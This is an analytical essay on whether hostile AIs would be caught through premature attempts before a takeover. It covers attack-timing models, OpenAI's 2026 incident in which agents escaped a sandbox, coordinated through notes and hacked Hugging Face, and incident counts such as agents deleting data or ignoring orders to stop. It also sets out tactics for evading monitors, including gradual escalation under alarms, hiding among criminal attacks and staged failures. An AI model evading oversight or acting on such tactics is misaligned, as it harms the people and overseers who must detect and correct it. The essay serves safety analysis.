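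The argument uses a simple model of 1,000 hostile AIs, each secretly gathering resources for an attack on humanity. Each AI needs 10 years to have a good chance of winning, say 80%, but doesn't know this. It estimates how long it needs and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years.

If F(t) is the probability that an AI's estimate is below t years, the chance that no AI has attacked by then is

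(1 − F(t))¹⁰⁰⁰.

Only about one estimate in 740 is below 4 years, but with 1,000 AIs there is a 74% chance that at least one AI makes an estimate that low. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, from an AI that was far from ready.

Having fewer AIs weakens the effect. The figures below follow from the same assumptions.

| Number of AIs | Median time of first attack | Chance that no AI attacks too early |
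|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

The 1,000 AIs must also make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if many are copies of the same model. If their estimates had a correlation of 0.75, the first attack would come at about 6.8 years on average instead of 3.5. If they all shared one estimate, no reckless AI would attack early and alert people to the rest. A world with millions of AI agents but only five or six leading developers may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

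The model also assumes that each AI is willing to gamble on its own estimate. A more careful AI would allow for its own overconfidence and wait longer. titotal replies that waiting is dangerous too, because people may discover the AI or replace it with a newer one, and that some AIs would attack even with poor odds. That is plausible for an AI that cares only about winning, but one with more modest aims might prefer to bargain with its developers or do nothing.

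In another version, developers release better AIs over five years, and the time needed to prepare falls from 10 years to 1. The typical first attack comes after 1.7 years, from an early AI that is 7.6 years too optimistic. The hostile AIs do better if takeover is extremely hard at first. When the preparation time starts at 100 years and falls to 1 over 50 years, even the most overconfident early AIs are still waiting when accurate later ones attack. When it starts at 70 years, the first attack is premature again.

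These AIs wait and then attack once. Escalating incrementally would let them test their estimates along the way, but this would help only an AI that interprets its tests well. In one of titotal's examples, two groups of people secretly test AI drones meant to seize a small country and get the same ambiguous results. One group decides it needs years more work, while the other decides it is ready.

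### Seen but not understood

People can see an attempt without realising what it is, as happened with Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Matsumoto and the bomb on Flight 434. They can also understand it and do too little. Suppose people see 20% of an AI's attempts, recognise a quarter of those as dangerous, and respond firmly enough to stop the AI in 40% of the cases they recognise. The chance that any one attempt ends the practice is then

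0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2%.

An AI whose attempts people often see could therefore last as long as one that they rarely see but always stop.

OpenAI had this problem in 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, its AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, agents were using such notes to communicate and had reached the internet without permission.

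A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed the security gap they knew about and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' notes. But the people in charge didn't know how the agents had been using the notes, and they let the tests resume. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

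Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' hacking only after someone notified the FBI. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the team that saw the early signs in May did not recognise them as the start of something larger.

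The incident is the closest real case so far to what the reply to the sceptic describes. The agents started with notes, then gained unauthorised internet access, and then broke into another company's computers. Their practice survived a repair that erased their notes. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced related kinds of cheating. But the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to take power, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

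### Are AI agents getting harder to watch?

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

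Monitors may be getting less information about what AI systems are doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The paper behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these changes are happening faster than its authors expected.

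AISI distinguishes between tracking an agent while it works and reconstructing afterwards what it did. Weaker monitoring could make both harder. If monitors miss an attempt and people can't reconstruct it from the records, they may never connect it with the next attempt. But more companies are watching their agents, so the overall chance of detection could be rising even as each model becomes harder to monitor. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

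### What the incident counts include

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to count cases in which AI systems acted against people's wishes outside the laboratory. For *Scheming in the wild*, they searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend, but they also counted related behaviour that was not secret, such as ignoring an order to stop.

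Researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and used language models to filter and score them. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first, looser filter rose only 1.7-fold. Much of the increase in incidents could still come from wider use of AI agents or more interest in reporting their misbehaviour.

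About three-quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score, and none had the highest. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, though one coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. In the most serious incident, an agent submitted code to a widely used software project and, when the volunteer in charge rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

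The same centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), it recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in 2026 by late August. July's increase doesn't establish a clear upward trend, because June's count was only half that of the month to 12 March. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

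Other counts vary widely because they use different definitions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping limits and deception. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports 148 additions in three months to a database of all kinds of AI harm. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents in September.

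These counts show that people notice many small failures, but not what share of them people notice. An incident enters the London team's data only if a user spotted it and posted about it. Some incidents took a long time to spot. In one case, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

### Hiding among ordinary attacks

Human criminals also use AI, and their attacks could hide an AI's own attempts. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts told Axios that open-source models could do the same within months. Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a security company, expected hackers to start by using AI agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster rather than to try new techniques. Defenders already have tools against many of hackers' existing tactics.

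If attacks become that cheap, an attacker may lose very little when one fails. A criminal whose AI agent fails to break into one company can send it to another, and the victims may not know who attacked them. This would support the survival claim for people who practise with AI.

A large number of such attacks would also make an AI acting on its own harder to recognise. Suppose a security team gets 1,000 alerts about criminals for every alert about such an AI, and has time to look closely at only one in 20. It would have a 5% chance of examining the alert about the AI, and even then it may mistake the AI for another criminal. The team would probably close the security gap either way, which would block one of the AI's methods but leave it free to look for others.

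### Getting used to small offences

People could also be less likely to react if attempts escalate gradually. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) describes four experiments in which participants acted as watchdogs. In one version, another person estimated how much money was in a series of jars, and the watchdog approved or rejected each estimate. Some watchdogs saw the estimates rise gradually, while others saw honest estimates that suddenly jumped. The watchdogs were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had risen gradually, at least partly because they failed to notice the change.

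Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The 2009 paper was not part of that case, but its results now deserve more caution.

An automatic alarm can have the same weakness. Suppose a bank's software raises an alarm when unexplained losses grow by more than 10% in a day. An AI that starts by taking $100 a day and increases the amount by 5% each day would be taking more than $13,000 a day after 100 days without setting it off. An alarm with a fixed limit of $1,000 a day would go off after 48 days, because the limit doesn't rise as the thefts grow, although its designer has to choose the right number in advance.

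The best-known example of people getting used to warning signs is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all, but engineers found damage after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their own rules, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one.

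The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but they could not prove that cold caused the damage, and their managers overruled them. Their records contained evidence that it did. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The discussion that night focused on flights with damage, which hid the contrast with the undamaged ones.

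Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster, and organisations also accept many small faults that really are harmless. But like NASA, an AI developer sees frequent small violations that usually do little harm, and it has a schedule to keep. OpenAI made a mistake similar to NASA's in July, when it repaired the fault it understood and restarted its tests.

### Would a warning shot help?

The case for warning shots is that a visible attack can frighten people into acting when years of argument have not persuaded them. titotal points to the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to the effect of the Chernobyl accident on nuclear power. If a hostile AI killed people in a failed attack, the public might demand strict limits even if experts thought the system never came close to succeeding. An accident caused by an incompetent AI that wasn't hostile could have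 the same effect.

A failed attack could also reassure people, because the first AI to attack is likely to be a poor planner and its attempt may look laughable. titotal thinks this reassurance would matter only if there were few hostile AIs, since a series of increasingly capable attacks would be hard to dismiss. Reassurance is therefore most likely when only three or four AIs are plotting, which is also when an early attack is least certain under the model.

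Some safety researchers worry that an AI might fail on purpose. For example, it might attempt a takeover only when a certain safety instruction is missing. Its developers might then conclude that the instruction works and rely on it for a more powerful model. The AI might also stage a failure so that governments halt rival AI projects while a hidden copy of it continues to prepare.

To stage a failure, an AI would have to predict how investigators will interpret the evidence and what they will do next, which an AI that acts only from habit could not do. But it could still mislead people without trying, because developers who penalise only the misconduct they notice may end up with records that make the AI look much safer than it is.

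### What people did in 2026

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot and acted on it. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused the reward-based training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

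The response had limits. Within about a week of OpenAI disclosing its part in the break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy release of the company's latest model, Axios reported. By late September, OpenAI had again paused training on its most capable models, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). The company also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. About two months later, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra.

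AISI responded in much the same way to its own incident, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people. Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for watching tests as they ran. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it was ready to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

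Governments reacted less directly. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had demanded urgent action. In late September, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, but Walker notes that its rules resembled what the companies were already doing. California could act faster against Waymo because it already controlled the company's permits. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that hurt nobody.

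The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

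Walker reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Someone who takes that view could treat a company's report of a dangerous incident as a sales tactic. The subpoenas may still reveal incidents that the companies had kept to themselves, which would let other people learn from them.

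The 2026 incidents therefore led to real changes within a few weeks, mostly at the organisations where the incidents happened. Those changes stopped the model that had led the break-in from practising further, but they do less about other AIs whose attempts nobody has noticed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies have been quick to lock down their systems but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. If the chance of someone noticing each attempt fell from 2% to 0.5%, an AI could expect to make about 200 attempts before anyone noticed, instead of about 50.

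## What about a final step that cannot be rehearsed?

An AI that wants to take control of a country could practise many of the skills it needs one at a time. It could break into one company's network or win over one official, and if it failed, it might be able to withdraw and try elsewhere. But at some point it has to act openly against the people who could shut it down, and they will use everything they have to stop it. If it failed at this step, it could not try again. It has to decide whether to take the step using evidence from earlier attempts, which were all easier to survive.

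### Sixty successes in a row

Suppose an AI has made 60 attempts and all of them worked. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 4.9%. The AI can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit after n attempts without a failure as

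p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 attempts, this is very close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Drug companies use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and medical journals have discussed it since 1975.

The limit falls slowly. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that people have a 2% chance of noticing each attempt.

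| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate is probably below | Chance that nobody noticed any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

An AI that wanted good evidence of 99% reliability would thus almost certainly attract attention while collecting it.

The rule also assumes that the next attempt is the same kind as the earlier ones. Suppose 54 of the 60 successes were against banks with no security team and only 6 were against banks with one. The exact formula then gives a limit of 39% for banks with a security team. The AI has never attacked a whole national banking system, so the formula gives no limit for such an attack.

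Even the count of successes may be wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" means little unless researchers looked thoroughly for harm and followed enough patients for long enough. An AI that counts a theft as a success once the money arrives may be including thefts that an auditor will discover next month.

If failure means shutdown, every AI still running will have a perfect record. If 1,000 AIs each had a 5% chance of failing each attempt, about 46 would survive 60 attempts, and each of those would still have a 5% chance of failing the next one.

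### Agents that try everything

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that no step is irreversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens to learning agents when steps can be irreversible.

The agent can't rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. It must eventually do as well as possible from its current position, whichever environment it is in. This standard, called asymptotic optimality, sounds undemanding because an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as anyone could from there.

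Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that no action it can take has a real chance of destroying it. They compare an incapacitated agent to a patient in a mental hospital whose carers have taken away even the pens. An AI that had beaten all its enemies but could still delete itself would not be incapacitated, and it would eventually delete itself.

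The proof relies on the agent being unable to rule anything out. Suppose it has tried an action 1,000 times with poor results and decides never to try it again. One environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st try. An agent that has to do well in every possible environment can't ignore this one, so it must keep trying the action. The same reasoning applies to every course of action a computer could specify, including fatal ones. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of destruction each time has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

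As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out, but he never did, so he could never be sure that he wasn't missing out.

The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers almost perfect rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop looking. It also doesn't limit how long the agent can do well before it destroys itself. That could be a million years, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI would fail before it had done great harm.

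The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that stop exploring. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a safe button that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain button that gives nothing until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this day never comes, and it values each day's reward 10% less than the previous day's. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth 0.59, on a scale where always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5. If the uncertain button still gives nothing on day 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward, but an agent that weighs dangers in the same way can also decline potentially fatal experiments, such as testing whether it can fly.

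To make that judgement, the agent has to estimate what the button will do before pressing it. The theorem therefore supports the sceptic against anyone who expects trial and error to work without foresight. It is much less of a problem for a language model, which has read about dangerous actions and doesn't need to try them to learn their effects.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Eventually it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. Exploration avoids disaster only if the mentor avoids it. An AI could learn from a hacker or a general this way, but no mentor could show it how an AI takes over a country.

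### People's first critical try

Writers on AI safety usually apply the idea of a first critical try to human developers. At some point, developers may build an AI that could take over if it chose to. If they are wrong about what it will choose, they won't be able to correct the mistake.

Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but this is too unlikely to worry about. People have also done very difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under similar enough conditions. The concern about AI therefore depends on a further claim, that people can't learn enough from AIs that are too weak to take over.

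He also asked when the critical moment would come. People could avoid it for a single AI by never letting one become powerful enough to take over alone. Preventing a group of AIs from taking over together would be harder, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. AIs might also seize power at about the same time without any agreement, for instance during a war that makes everyone vulnerable. If they did so separately over many years, people would have more time to notice and respond, and there might be no single step that looked final.

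Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is much more pessimistic about how far practice can help. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that vapours from its fuel system leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe prepared to restart its engine. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

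An earlier probe, Viking 1, shows why being able to correct mistakes may not be enough. Engineers could send it new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, its battery was wearing out, so they sent an update to manage the battery better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could no longer receive a correction. Developers who rely on being able to retrain or shut down an AI could likewise lose that ability if the AI, or their own mistake, disables the controls.

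Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders defended the forested Ardennes lightly because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and more likely a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. They disregarded war games suggesting that Germany might attack there. Germany attacked there in May 1940, and France fell within weeks. Yudkowsky argues that France could survive losing many small fights but not the whole campaign, and that the lessons France drew from the First World War had made it confident in the wrong plan.

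One reader of the post objected that the forts had worked as intended. French planners wanted the forts to push the German army into Belgium, where the French army would meet it in one decisive battle. France lost that battle. This makes the example more useful, because a test of the forts alone could have succeeded without revealing that the plan would fail.

### How much do earlier tries teach?

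Most of the replies to Yudkowsky accept that there will be a first critical try but disagree with him about how much people can learn before it. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote that each new level of AI ability brings some chance of irrecoverable disaster, and that work with weaker systems can reduce this chance substantially. How far it falls depends on the time available and on how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

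Yudkowsky answers that an AI too weak to win has a good reason to behave. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, even if their character never changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, adds that a rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is on a test stand. An AI may try, and then behave well only in tests. Safety tests are therefore less informative than engineering tests of the same length, though they could still reveal an AI that is bad at hiding its aims.

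Nobody in the discussion could say how much of what is learned from weaker AIs applies to stronger ones, but a former aerospace engineer gave failure figures for very small satellites called CubeSats. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or lost it within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. He attributed most of the improvement to companies launching many copies of one design and universities buying parts that had already flown. Both practices made each launch more like previous ones. According to Kokotajlo, AI developers tend to combine many changes in each new model, which makes past experience a weaker guide.

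Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each of two tries has a one in three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% to 90% if companies keep racing each other, but this is his judgement, not a result of the arithmetic. He suggests making tests so realistic that the real event is no longer a first try, or adding enough safeguards that a failure is no longer critical.

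### The AI has one try too

An AI that wants power has the same difficulty. It can't find out how people would respond to a takeover without attempting one, and it rehearses before anyone is fighting back. If people can learn little about strong AIs from their experience with weak ones, the AI may likewise learn little about a country on alert from its experience with unsuspecting victims.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that both sides in a war get only one try, yet one of them often wins. Germany, for example, had never sent a modern armoured force through the Ardennes against France, but its plan worked. The argument holds when one side's failure is the other's success, because the lack of a second chance then can't make both sides likely to fail.

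A single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a series does. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning any single contest with people. In a best-of-five series with the same odds each time, its chance of winning falls to 16%. Incremental escalation gives the AI more practice, but if people fight back at each stage, it also turns one contest into many. A weaker AI would gain from escalating this way only if practice improved its odds by more than the extra rounds reduced them.

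A takeover also differs from a two-sided war in ways that are mostly worse for people. Both sides can lose, for example if an AI releases a disease that kills nearly everyone and then can't keep the power stations running. A defeat may also be final for one AI but not for the others. If ten AIs each made one attempt with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, which is too pessimistic, but so far they have learned much more about the AI they caught than about AIs in general.

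Another commenter thought that a superintelligence would not need practice, just as an adult doesn't need to rehearse before playing chess against a baby. But nobody can simulate a society as exactly as a computer can simulate chess. The first AI to attempt a takeover may also be far from superintelligent, since the most overconfident AI is likely to attack before the most capable one.

### Learning from what nearly happened

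Organisations that deal with wars and major accidents often have few or no cases to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they can still learn. One way is to examine each event in more detail and ask several people to interpret it. Another is to study near misses and imagine how past events could have gone differently.

An AI could be quite good at explaining why an attempt failed. A single failed break-in may leave thousands of lines of records, and several copies of the AI could each propose an explanation, though they may all propose the same wrong one.

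Near misses are harder to interpret. A near-collision between two aircraft shows that a collision could happen, but also that the pilots could avoid it. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports 21 near-collisions in 253,360 encounters between aircraft at Atlanta's airport and 5 in 16,433 at Memphis. The rate at Memphis was almost four times as high, though five events are too few to be sure of the difference. The researchers compared Atlanta with another airport and asked whether more near-collisions meant greater danger or greater skill at flying close together.

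A near miss can look different once people know what followed. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, gives the example of a storage tank that explodes after a series of near misses. Investigators will call them warnings, but other parts of the plant may have had just as many near misses and never exploded. Similarly, suppose a bank's auditor opens a file on an AI's thefts and closes it a week later. The AI could conclude that its cover story works or that it nearly got caught. To tell which is right, it needs some idea of how auditors decide which files to close, so even what it learns from experience depends on a predictive model.

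Learning from imagined histories depends completely on a final step that cannot be rehearsed. Imagined histories can be right, as the French war games about the Ardennes were, but a commander who has seen many imagined attacks still has to decide which to prepare for. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had calculated in classified reports how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode the way it later did. The manuals prohibited operators from approaching those conditions, but the control room did not display a key number they needed to follow that rule. An AI could imagine far more histories than a committee of generals could, including many more wrong ones.

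### Could thought replace the experiments?

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could design tiny self-copying machines and get people to build the first ones, for instance by emailing protein designs to a laboratory. It could then quickly replace the people it depends on. If so, it could skip most of the small trials before the final step.

A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that no amount of intelligence can supply missing data. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every component on it. No such components exist for nanomachines that are not based on biology. The laws of physics are known in enough detail, but applying them directly to a large, complex machine would take far too much computation. The AI would therefore need years of experiments in good laboratories,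 and these would be hard to disguise because experiments on something else would teach it little about nanomachines.

Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have been wrong about proteins. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not work out how a protein folds into its shape. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that was far from superintelligent, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. A designer would also have an easier task than AlphaFold, because it could choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways.

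AlphaFold is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a problem is unsolvable because it looks complicated. But it could do without new experiments because it learned from a database of protein shapes that scientists had measured over several decades. No such database exists for machines that nobody has built. Predicting a shape is also only part of designing a machine that moves, finds materials and copies itself.

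Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an AI could simulate a few building blocks in great detail and use much simpler simulations for the whole machine. Chip designers do something similar when they simulate a single transistor in great detail, then treat it as a simple part when designing a circuit. This would greatly reduce the number of experiments, although the AI would still have to check that the blocks behaved as predicted when combined.

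The dispute is therefore mostly about how many experiments an AI would need and whether people would notice them. The critic conceded that better robots and automated factories could weaken the argument, since an AI could then run more of the experiments itself.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, an AI might not be able to plan a political takeover by thought alone, because people are much harder to simulate than molecules. Self-copying machines would help mainly because an AI would hardly need to predict what people would do if it could overpower everyone before they reacted. The critic noted that an AI without such machines might find easier ways to kill people, but it would then have nobody to make its chips or run its power stations.
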